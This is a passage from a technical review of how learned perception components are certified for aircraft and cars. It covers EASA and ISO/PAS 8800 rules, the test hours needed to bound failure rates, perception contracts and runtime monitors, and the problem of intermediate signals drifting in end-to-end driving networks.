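For a network with a million 32-bit weights and a million training images, the bound comes to 3.3, or 330 percentage points. It is correct but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. Theorists have found tighter bounds for some networks, but a large independent test set is simpler to use and usually gives a better answer.

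The 2024 concept paper left some of its advice on compliance to be completed from research, in particular from the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the project's final report, says that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis worked on the project for two years with European Union funding. They examined methods and tools for assessing generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". Bezzecchi and colleagues say MLEAP directly supports the objective on generalisation bounds, which suggests that EASA set the objective before it knew how applicants could meet it.

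### Moving the model to the aircraft

Before a network can run on an aircraft, engineers usually convert it to another format. They may also shrink it, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Suppose the system reports a sign whenever the network's score is at least 0.5. If a score of 0.502 becomes 0.498 after conversion, the system no longer reports the sign.

EASA therefore requires developers to document every conversion and show that it did not make the model worse. They can run the same images through the model before and after conversion and examine each difference. Comparing only overall accuracy is not enough, because two versions with the same accuracy may miss different signs. If the manufacturer later changes the aircraft's computer, it must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

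The evidence can also go out of date even if the weights stay the same. If airports replace their signs with brighter ones, a network trained on the old signs may make more errors. EASA calls this model drift and wants systems to record data during operation so that developers can detect drift and investigators can reconstruct accidents.

### Using the existing standards up to DAL C

A team may not need learning assurance if a failure would have only minor effects, because DAL D, the level for such failures, omits the objectives that a network cannot meet. Dmitriev and colleagues proposed a scheme for that level in which the text specifying the network serves as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements. The software requirements therefore comply with the system requirements automatically, and testers check the finished program against the same text.

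The first version of the sign classifier relied on evidence about data and training instead of a trace to code. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a presentation from the Technical University of Munich, gives the classifier's precision as 99 per cent on an independent test set. Precision does not measure how many signs the network missed.

For DAL C, the researchers added a second network and a monitor. The two networks have different architectures, and different people wrote them in different programming languages. One was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only DAL D, although the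 whole system is DAL C.

The monitor measures agreement on position by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any value of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size reach this value even when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The researchers chose the threshold so that the system would answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and did not derive it from the position error an aircraft could tolerate. The distribution behind the choice also contains a mistake, because they report a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

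This design protects better against false signs than against missed ones. If each network independently misses 5 per cent of signs, 9.75 per cent of signs are missed by at least one network, and the system gives no valid warning for those. The invalid flag might alert the pilots to a problem, but not to the holding position ahead. The monitor also can't detect an error that both networks make, and both data sets followed the same requirements, which don't cover night.

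The researchers considered 23 objectives that DAL C adds. They say they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the installed program, and justified five by the architecture. In their detailed list, however, they justify only four by the architecture, including traceability and statement coverage, and treat the fifth, on data and control links between components, as outside the study. An applicant who followed this design would still have to test the installed program and persuade the authority that the networks are independent. EASA does not lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system.

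### The aviation rules at the end of 2026

EASA is turning its concept papers into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people under their oversight (Level 2). EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be, and that safety-related systems may not learn in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

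The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. The document is guidance for discussion, and applicants cannot treat it as an accepted way to comply.

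The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 would supply more of the practical detail. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, describes a first issue that covers only models trained offline under supervision, at DAL C or lower, so developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The committee says it is being cautious because the technology is new. An SAE ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

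### ISO/PAS 8800 and cars

In December 2024 ISO published the corresponding document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard, with less agreement behind it.

Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262, which still supplies the hazard analysis, the safety goals and the ASILs. Once engineers have allocated a safety requirement to an AI system, they follow ISO/PAS 8800 to refine that requirement, write requirements on the data, and train and test the model. They also build an assurance argument and plan how to monitor the system on the road. ISO 26262 also covers the conventional parts of the car.

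The standards for a pedestrian detector cover different causes of failure. Engineers start from ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a memory chip fault that corrupts a weight or a bug in the inference code. ISO 21448 covers cases where everything works as designed but the detector misses a pedestrian, for example against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to causes specific to AI, such as a training set with too few low-sun images.

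Unlike the draft aviation standard, ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude the highest levels, so a manufacturer can use it for an ASIL D function. But it doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so the manufacturer has to derive and defend one, with all the difficulties of the York lane-centring case.

### How many hours a failure rate takes

Testing can put an upper bound on a failure rate without any knowledge of how the software works. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

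Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, as in the York requirement for the whole car, takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving, which would take a thousand cars 34 years driving day and night. The next table applies the same rule to the FAA's limits, assuming ten test aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of failure | Usual software level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for ten aircraft |
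|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

Flight tests can therefore confirm the limit directly for minor failures. For major failures, engineers would need a larger fleet, recorded data or simulation. For the two most severe levels, direct testing before approval is not feasible. The scope of the first issue of ED-324 ends at about the same point, although its committee did not cite this calculation.

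One failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the system meets the York limit would take 470 million hours. If the developers respond by retraining the network, its weights change and the count of test hours starts again.

Engineers can sometimes test a function per use instead of per hour of operation. Pai's component is allowed to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, and showing that it meets this limit takes 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. A million images from 1,000 approaches would not be enough, because images from the same approach are not independent. Simulated approaches count as evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the network fail.

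Splitting a function between two networks does not avoid the problem. Engineers could test each network for 30,000 hours and show that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours. As with redundant hardware channels, those results imply that both fail together at a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour only if the failures are independent. Confirming that rate by testing would again take about 300 million hours with both networks running.

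### Process evidence without a failure rate

Learning assurance consists largely of evidence about the development process, which cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per hour. A developer can document every image and still train a network that fails once a day. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the company behind the altitude adviser, report that the FAA has a related concern. The agency thinks the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over the deployed model. It wants applicants to write requirements on measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

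Defenders of the process can correctly reply that DO-178C never bounded a failure rate either. Even at DAL A, regulators rely on confidence in how the developers worked.

But the comparison favours written software in two ways. Its reviewers can examine the software itself, whereas reviewers of a training set cannot see what the network learned from it. Its developers also have to correct or explain every error they find, while developers of a pedestrian detector release it knowing that it will miss some pedestrians, and so need to know how often. The committee's own slides reflect both ways of thinking, describing a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like other software, but also equating safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

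Process evidence for a learned component is therefore best used to support a measured error rate. The records of origin and independence show that the test data were fit for purpose, and the comparison on the target shows that the result still applies after installation. This combination can be convincing at DAL D, because testing can demonstrate the required rate. Testing cannot do so at DAL A and B, so the claim would have to depend on process evidence, which has no track record of supporting such claims.

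The FAA plans to build that record gradually, starting with low-criticality functions. If a thousand aircraft used the same advisory network for 3,000 hours each in a year, and nobody found a failure, the failure rate would be below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. Someone would have to check the advice for errors, since pilots may ignore a bad recommendation. The result would also apply only to that network in those conditions. Regulators would need similar records from many networks before they could judge whether the process reliably produces networks with low failure rates.

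## Proving a system property around a learned perception component

Engineers can't test an aircraft for billions of hours before approval, and no known method can prove that a large network interprets every image correctly. They can still use the assume-guarantee rule to prove that the conventional components keep the vehicle safe as long as the network's output satisfies an assumption, such as overestimating a distance by less than 3 m. They need separate evidence that the output satisfies the assumption.

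The perception component's output must have a physical meaning, such as a distance, that engineers can compare with the true value. A network that turns images directly into steering commands produces no distance estimate to constrain.

### Proving what the network does in small regions

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed writing assume-guarantee contracts for the network itself. The method groups training examples that lie close together and share a label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives that label to every input in the region around each group. Each proved region becomes a contract whose assumption is that the input lies in the region. On a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, the method produced proofs for 177 regions. The solver ruled out every wrong label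 in 125 of them and particular wrong labels in the other 52.

Inputs outside the proved regions need a run-time guard that makes the system take a fail-safe action. With a camera, the guard would probably trigger most of the time, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers and a new photograph of a road rarely matches an old one closely at every pixel. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead models how an image shifts and distorts as the vehicle's state changes. It uses this model to bound the states that the vehicle can reach, and demonstrates the method on benchmark control problems.

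### Computing the weakest assumption

The 2018 proposal left open how to relate contracts on a network to the safety of the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues solved this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) by leaving the network out of the analysis and computing the weakest assumption about its output that keeps the system safe. For the braking car, finding this assumption took one subtraction, which gave the 3 m limit, but engineers need an algorithm when safety depends on the order in which errors occur.

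Their example is an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. At each step the controller steers left, right or straight.

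Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the model is safe with perfect perception. They then allowed the network to return any estimate at any time and ran the following algorithm:

1. Combine the model of the controller and aircraft with the safety property, so that every violation leads to an error state. Keep only the estimates and true states visible.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error without receiving another estimate, mark that state as an error too.
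3. Merge histories that look identical from outside. If any of them ends in an error, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Place no restriction on sequences that the model can never produce.
5. Delete the error state. What remains is the assumption.

When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the assumption permits all nine estimates, because the controller can recover from one wrong turn. If the estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves to the right strip and points right. Only three estimates are then safe: centre strip pointing right, right strip pointing straight, and right strip pointing right. The first two are wrong, but they make the controller turn left, as the correct one does.

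Engineers often don't know which perception errors cause the vehicle to fail, but for this small system the algorithm identifies them. Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract a rule for each true state, such as the three permitted estimates above. Testers can apply these rules to single labelled images, whereas the full assumption concerns sequences. The rules are slightly stricter than necessary, but a network whose estimates always followed them would satisfy the assumption. An industrial partner is using them to help write requirements for the network.

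The assumption remains valid when someone retrains the network or replaces the camera, since the algorithm uses no data from either. But the assumption depends on the model of the aircraft, which is crude here. With three strips, each turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole strip.

### Monitoring the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they check it during operation. The aircraft's true position isn't available then, so they compute a second assumption that mentions only the estimates. This version is more restrictive because it has to allow for every true state consistent with the estimates so far. In some systems no condition on the estimates alone would be enough, and the algorithm would return an empty assumption. For the taxiing aircraft it returns a usable one. With three strips, the assumption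 has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft, and takes less than a tenth of a second to compute. With a finer model of 101 strips, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and takes 82 seconds. A monitor aborts the run as soon as an estimate violates the assumption.

To estimate how often that would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used the resulting probabilities in a model. In the published version, the network places the aircraft in the centre strip 68 per cent of the time when it is actually in the left strip. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, the network's estimate makes it turn right 29 per cent of the time, and the next estimate after such a turn is unsafe 26 per cent of the time. If left turns are included, the monitor would stop the aircraft within two estimates in about 8 per cent of runs. The probability of a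 stop approaches 1 over longer runs for both networks they tried, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

The model draws each error independently, given the aircraft's true state, but a shadow across the taxiway might mislead the network for several seconds, so the 8 per cent figure could be quite inaccurate. The safety guarantee is unaffected because the assumption covers every sequence of estimates, including one that repeats the same error. However, the guarantee requires that aborting is safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one about to land needs something else to take over.

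### Fitting a contract to the network's errors

The weakest assumption describes what the vehicle can tolerate, and a perception contract also takes account of what the network does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map *M* that gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment under consideration, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
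- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates from these sets the controller receives.

Larger sets make it easier for the network to conform to the contract but harder to prove the system correct. Researchers first showed that a contract could meet both demands to a useful degree in lane keeping, where the car's state has only three dimensions. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes an early method that fits the centre of each set to data, then analyses the control program to find a size and shape that keep the vehicle safe. CBMC, a program verifier, can check the resulting system. Because the method builds in correctness, the remaining work is to measure how closely the sets match the real network.

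Li and colleagues reverse the priority by fixing the conformance they want and then looking for conditions in which the contract is also correct. To reach a conformance of at least *r* with a margin ε and a probability δ of being wrong, they draw

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples of states and environments and run the perception system on each. One regression gives the centre of each set. A second gives a radius large enough to include a share *r* + ε of the samples.

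The method was tested on a simulated landing system. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The two environmental variables are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. With *r* = 90 per cent, ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent, the formula requires about 34,500 samples, and the test used 40,000.

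The algorithm then computes every state that the aircraft could reach if its estimates came from the contract. If all these states lie in the corridor, the proof is finished. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some lie inside, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some of the lighting conditions, fits a new contract and tries again.

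After 12 rounds, the method found a set of lighting conditions in which the contract was correct and 92.4 per cent of the samples conformed. It had removed much of the range with very dim or very bright light, and a patch of nearly normal brightness in which sun glare hid the key points. In dimmer light, the same sun angle helped the network. The result is useful for defining an ODD even without the proof, because an engineer who set separate limits on brightness and sun angle would either miss this interaction or exclude conditions in which the system works.

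In simulation, all 30 landings in the conditions the algorithm accepted stayed in the corridor, while eight of the ten in the conditions it rejected left the corridor. The algorithm found a counterexample for a wider range of starting heights, from 100 to 140 m, and all 30 simulations from that region failed.

### What 92 per cent conformance proves

The proof covers a landing only if every estimate during the landing conforms to the contract. The 30 successful simulations produced about 30,000 estimates, of which roughly 410 did not conform, or about 14 per landing. If these were spread at random, only about one landing in a million would have none. The aircraft evidently tolerates some of them, although one of the 30 landings left the calculated reachable region. The proof does not establish how many nonconforming estimates the aircraft can tolerate, or how many in a row. The evidence for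 safe landings is therefore mostly the 30 simulations, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, as were the 30 runs of the warehouse robot.

The conformance percentage, like the averages in the York lane-centring case, is the same whether the bad estimates are scattered or come one after another just before touchdown.

The calculation of the margin ε also assumes that Li and colleagues fixed the contract before drawing the samples, but they fitted it to those same samples. Their method of shrinking the environment also discards conditions in which the estimates were poor. With 40,000 samples and a simple regression the effect may be small, but checking the contract on fresh samples would remove the doubt.

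The choice of where to sample also matters. The proof requires conformance in every state that the vehicle can reach, but those states depend on the network's errors, which the sampling is meant to measure. Li and colleagues avoid this circularity by sampling from a region much larger than the aircraft should need. But an average over a large region can hide a dangerous part of it. Suppose a lane detector conforms in 99 per cent of sampled positions, and all the failures occur within 20 cm of the lane's edge. A centred car almost never goes there, but if a gust pushes it to the edge, the detector fails when the controller needs it.

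This difficulty is greater in their second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its position estimator combines each new image with earlier ones, so the error depends on the path as well as the current state. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path. They aimed for only 70 per cent conformance because the perception system was very sensitive, and measured 72.4 per cent. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 in the rejected conditions were unsafe. These results apply to a drone that stays near its planned path, since one that strays will reach states and image histories for which there are few samples.

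### Using contracts during operation

A controller cannot look up *M*(*x*) because it doesn't know the true state *x*. It can instead use an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set of states that could have produced it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained one on 5,000 measurements from a real quadcopter that used a camera to locate a landing pad. Their contract returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. If the ellipsoid fits in a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while the same program without the learned ellipsoid failed in nine.

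Sun and colleagues also changed how far the camera images lagged behind the measurements of the quadcopter's own position. The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19 per cent of measurements with the lag used in training, and in 11 per cent with the longest lag. Changing a buffer setting could therefore invalidate the contract even if the perception software stayed the same. (They describe each test as about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33 per cent, so either that count or the 0.19 per cent must be wrong.)

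*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the same idea to the car that uses YOLO and LaneNet. The method trains a network to produce a range of possible true states for each perception estimate. The car then acts as though the riskiest of these were true, usually the one closest to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of the lane. In simulations of 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, the car was always safe with perfect perception. With YOLO and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine combinations with clear skies, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer to finish.

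In the 12 remaining cases, the researchers found that the true state had at some point been outside the predicted range. On separate test data, it was inside the range 91.2 per cent of the time. Non-conformance may not fully explain the 12 failures, however, because one of the three controllers accounted for nine of them and another for none, on the same roads and in the same weather. The choice of controller must affect either which states the car gets into or how much harm a bad estimate does in those states.

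The correction comes with a proof that assumes any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough to stop for an obstacle at 20 m will also stop for one at 25 m. The assumption doesn't hold in general for steering. If the car could be either 1 m to the right of the lane centre or 0.9 m to the left, the position on the right is riskier and calls for steering left. But if the car is actually on the left, steering left takes it out of the lane.

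Designers can also account for the error bound when they plan the vehicle's path. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fit a bound that varies with the vehicle's state and plan the path and controller together, so the vehicle may detour through places where its camera works better. Their guarantee holds only if the bound is valid. They describe the bound as most reliable near the data used to calibrate it, and the fitting procedure allows some of those data to exceed it. In 750 simulated runs with a car, 1.6 per cent broke a constraint, compared with 6.5 per cent for a controller designed as if perception were perfect. Because a valid proof rules out such violations when its assumptions hold, the bound or another assumption must have failed in about 12 runs.

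### Combining proofs, guarantees and tests

The assume-guarantee rule requires contracts that always hold, so it doesn't cover a contract that holds in 95 per cent of runs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to contracts that hold with a given probability. The tool accepts three types of evidence for a contract: a proof written in Lean and checked by computer, a set of simulated runs, or an assumption such as a supplier's guarantee. It uses Pacti to help combine the evidence, then produces an assurance case that records which evidence supports each claim.

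Suppose one contract holds in at least a share *p*₁ of runs and another in at least *p*₂. The first fails in at most 1 − *p*₁ of runs and the second in at most 1 − *p*₂. In the worst case they never fail in the same run, so both hold in at least

1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

of runs. This bound needs no assumption that the failures are independent, unlike the calculations for redundant channels. If tests established *p*₁ with confidence *c*₁ and *p*₂ with confidence *c*₂, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined bound has confidence *c*₁*c*₂.

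Vin and colleagues apply this to a simplified emergency-braking system that must keep the car more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead:

| Contract | Evidence | Minimum probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance estimate is within 0.1 m | Proof and simulation | 95.59% | 99.9% |
| The controller brakes fully when the estimate is too short | Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car at the stated rate | Assumption | 99.00% | 99.9% |
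| The speedometer is exact | Assumption | 100% | 100% |
| The car keeps its distance | Composition of the above | 94.59% | 99.8% |

The bound in the last row is 0.9559 + 0.9900 − 1 = 0.9459, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998. The bound becomes weak when a system has many uncertain parts. If ten contracts each hold in 99 per cent of runs, it guarantees only that all ten hold together in at least 90 per cent of runs.

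Assuming that the two tests provide independent evidence makes little difference at these confidence levels. If they were not independent, the same worst-case argument would give a confidence of 0.999 + 0.999 − 1, or 99.8 per cent. A mistake shared by both tests is more serious. If both use a simulator that gives wet roads too much grip, neither 99.9 per cent figure applies to real roads, and no formula for combining the figures will correct that.

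### Testing only where there is no guarantee

The distance estimate in the braking system is the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's supplier does so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. This proves the perception contract for 35 per cent of the simulated scenes without constraining the learned component.

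To cover the remaining scenes, Vin and colleagues introduce an operator called weak merge. It joins two contracts on the same component into one that applies when either assumption holds and guarantees that at least one of the two guarantees holds. Here both contracts guarantee the same accuracy, so nothing is lost. If the first assumption holds in a share *q* of scenes, and the contracts hold with probabilities *p*₁ where it does and *p*₂ where it doesn't, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

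*p*₁*q* + *p*₂(1 − *q*).

The tool draws scenes at random, counts those in the proved part as passes, and simulates only the rest. In eight hours it counted 1,876 scenes as passes without simulation and simulated 3,643 others, of which 197 violated the contract.

Without the suppliers' guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 91.55 per cent for the whole system, compared with 94.59 per cent with them. Vin and colleagues describe the lower figure as the result of testing the system as a whole, but according to their assurance case, those tests checked whether the distance estimate stayed within 0.1 m, and the tool then combined the result with the same 99 per cent for the brakes. Many errors above 0.1 m would cause no harm. If none of the 3,594 valid runs had brought the car within 5 m of the vehicle ahead, a direct test of that requirement would have given about 99.8 per cent.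 Vin and colleagues don't report how many runs did, so the braking case doesn't show that composition is better than whole-system testing.

The second case makes a fairer comparison. A drone has to fly along a wall without coming within 1 m of the wall or the floor, and must approach either surface when it is far enough away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Suppliers' guarantees and proofs cover the scenes with good reception and light wind, which make up 53 per cent of the total. In eight hours, whole-system testing completed 1,752 runs without a failure, which shows with 99.9 per cent confidence that the drone meets the requirement in at least 99.61 per cent of runs. In the same time, the compositional method simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and added 1,980 scenes covered by proof, which raised that lower bound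 to 99.81 per cent. This halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from about one run in 250 to one in 500.

Writing the proofs also takes effort, which the comparison doesn't include. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. They still have to check that the contracts describe what they want.

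### From the simulator to the road

Both case studies used simple sensor models instead of a real perception network. Each model took the true distance or position from the simulator and added an error. The braking system's camera, for example, returned the true distance plus a little random noise. The drone's software takes the median of two sensor readings and its own previous estimate, which limits the effect of an isolated bad reading. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction for several seconds, the median will shift in that direction too. Whole simulated runs can reveal this problem only if the error model includes such episodes.

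The bounds also depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the car is sold in a rainy region where only 10 per cent of scenes meet both suppliers' conditions, instead of 35 per cent. The tests established 93.34 per cent for the other scenes, so perception would meet its contract in at least 94.0 per cent of all scenes, and the bound for the whole system would fall to 93.0 per cent. If heavy rain also became more common among the other scenes, the 93.34 per cent would no longer apply.

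Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work, and Li and colleagues warn that their contracts are meaningful only if deployment conditions match those they sampled. By contrast, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sampled runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then validates the guarantee offline in a deployment setting.

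A false guarantee from a supplier would be harder to detect. If the radar sometimes mismeasures the distance to a wide lorry in clear weather, the proof doesn't hold for those scenes, but ScenicProver counts them as passes without running them. Simulating them wouldn't reveal the error, because the simulated radar satisfies the guarantee by design. Engineers would have to compare the real radar's readings with distances measured on the road.

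## Assuring a system whose stages were trained as one network

A perception contract needs an estimate with a physical meaning, such as a distance. Many developers of self-driving cars now train the whole path from sensors to driving on one final objective, and the resulting end-to-end systems may not produce any such estimate.

The term "end-to-end" covers very different designs, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "increasingly overloaded" in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In the simplest design, one network turns camera pixels directly into a steering angle, so engineers have no internal component to write a contract for.

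Other systems keep named modules but train them together. UniAD, a research model from 2023, has modules that track other road users, map the road and forecast movements, followed by a planner. Engineers can write a contract for the positions that the tracker outputs, but joint training can change what those positions mean, even when the car drives exactly as before.

### A 40-metre gap that reads as 20

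Suppose the first stage of a car's software measures the distance *d* to the vehicle ahead, and the second stage sets the speed *v*. The first stage multiplies the distance by a gain *a* to produce a signal *z*, which the second stage multiplies by a gain *b*:

*z* = *a* × *d*

*v* = *b* × *z* = *a* × *b* × *d*

With *a* = 1, the signal is the distance in metres. Other gains give the same speed:

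| First-stage gain | Second-stage gain | Signal at 40 m | Speed at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 m/s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 m/s |
| 2 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 m/s |

The training objective compares the car's speed with the correct speed, and the car's speed depends only on the product of the gains. The objective therefore does not favor the first row, and all three versions perform identically in any driving test.

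The difference appears when another component reads the signal as metres. In the second row, a replacement planner with the original gain of 0.5 would drive at 10 m/s instead of 20. A monitor that brakes when the signal falls to 38 would brake 76 m from an obstacle. The third row is more dangerous, because the obstacle is 19 m away when the signal reads 38. If braking starts half a second later, a car travelling at 20 m/s has 9 m left. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 9) = 16 m/s.

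Engineers can detect this kind of drift by placing a target at known distances and comparing the readings. Drift that depends on the situation is harder to find. Suppose the second stage brakes when the signal reaches 40, but the human drivers in the training data brake 40 m before a stopped car and 50 m before a pedestrian. Joint training can match both habits by making the first stage output 40 for a pedestrian who is 50 m away. The car then drives more like the human drivers, but its estimate of the distance to the pedestrian is 10 m too short.

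Developers can add a penalty for errors in the intermediate signal. In the pedestrian example, the penalty pulls the reading towards 50 m and the driving objective pulls it towards 40 m. If training minimises the sum of the two squared errors with equal weight, the reading settles at 45 m, which is still outside a contract that allows 2 m of error.

Researchers have studied the same problem in neuro-symbolic systems, where a network recognises concepts and logical rules turn them into an answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible even though its concepts don't match the true ones. For example, if the rule is to stop for red lights and for pedestrians, a network can confuse the two and still stop every time. If engineers later add a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights, an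 ambulance using this network may fail to stop for pedestrians because it mistakes them for red lights.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that maximising accuracy alone cannot rule out wrong concepts if they also lead to the right answers. If the system also learns its rules, errors in the concepts and the rules can cancel out, like the two gains. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) adds that training on labelled concepts can make the concepts accurate without making the learned rules correct.

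### Testing the intermediate outputs

One way to test whether a module's output still has its stated meaning is to connect it to a component that relies on that meaning. Look (2026) did this with UniAD in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. He froze the model and replaced its learned planner with sixteen conventional ones, which read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks. He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real drives as photorealistic images and inserts extra cars.

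Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, and it hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for the learned planner. A planner that steers around objects by their reported positions could hardly have done so well if those positions had been wrong by a factor of two. But the experiment doesn't measure how accurate the positions are, and a perception contract would need that measurement.

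Look also used the substitution to diagnose crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best conventional planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and he could not attribute the crashes to either perception or planning. Even the attribution of the 31 is not quite certain, because the planners used the same perception network but put the car in different places, which gave the network different images. The network might have missed an obstacle only from a position that UniAD's faster planner reached. Rerunning the scenarios with the simulator's true object positions would help settle this, but Look leaves that to future work.

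Accurate module outputs also don't prove that the learned planner uses them. UniAD's planner reads the modules' internal features, so the tracker could report a pedestrian correctly while the planner responds to something else. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) paired a frozen driving planner with a language model that generates factual statements about the scene. Further training made the statements more accurate, but the two learned components that read them showed no detectable benefit.

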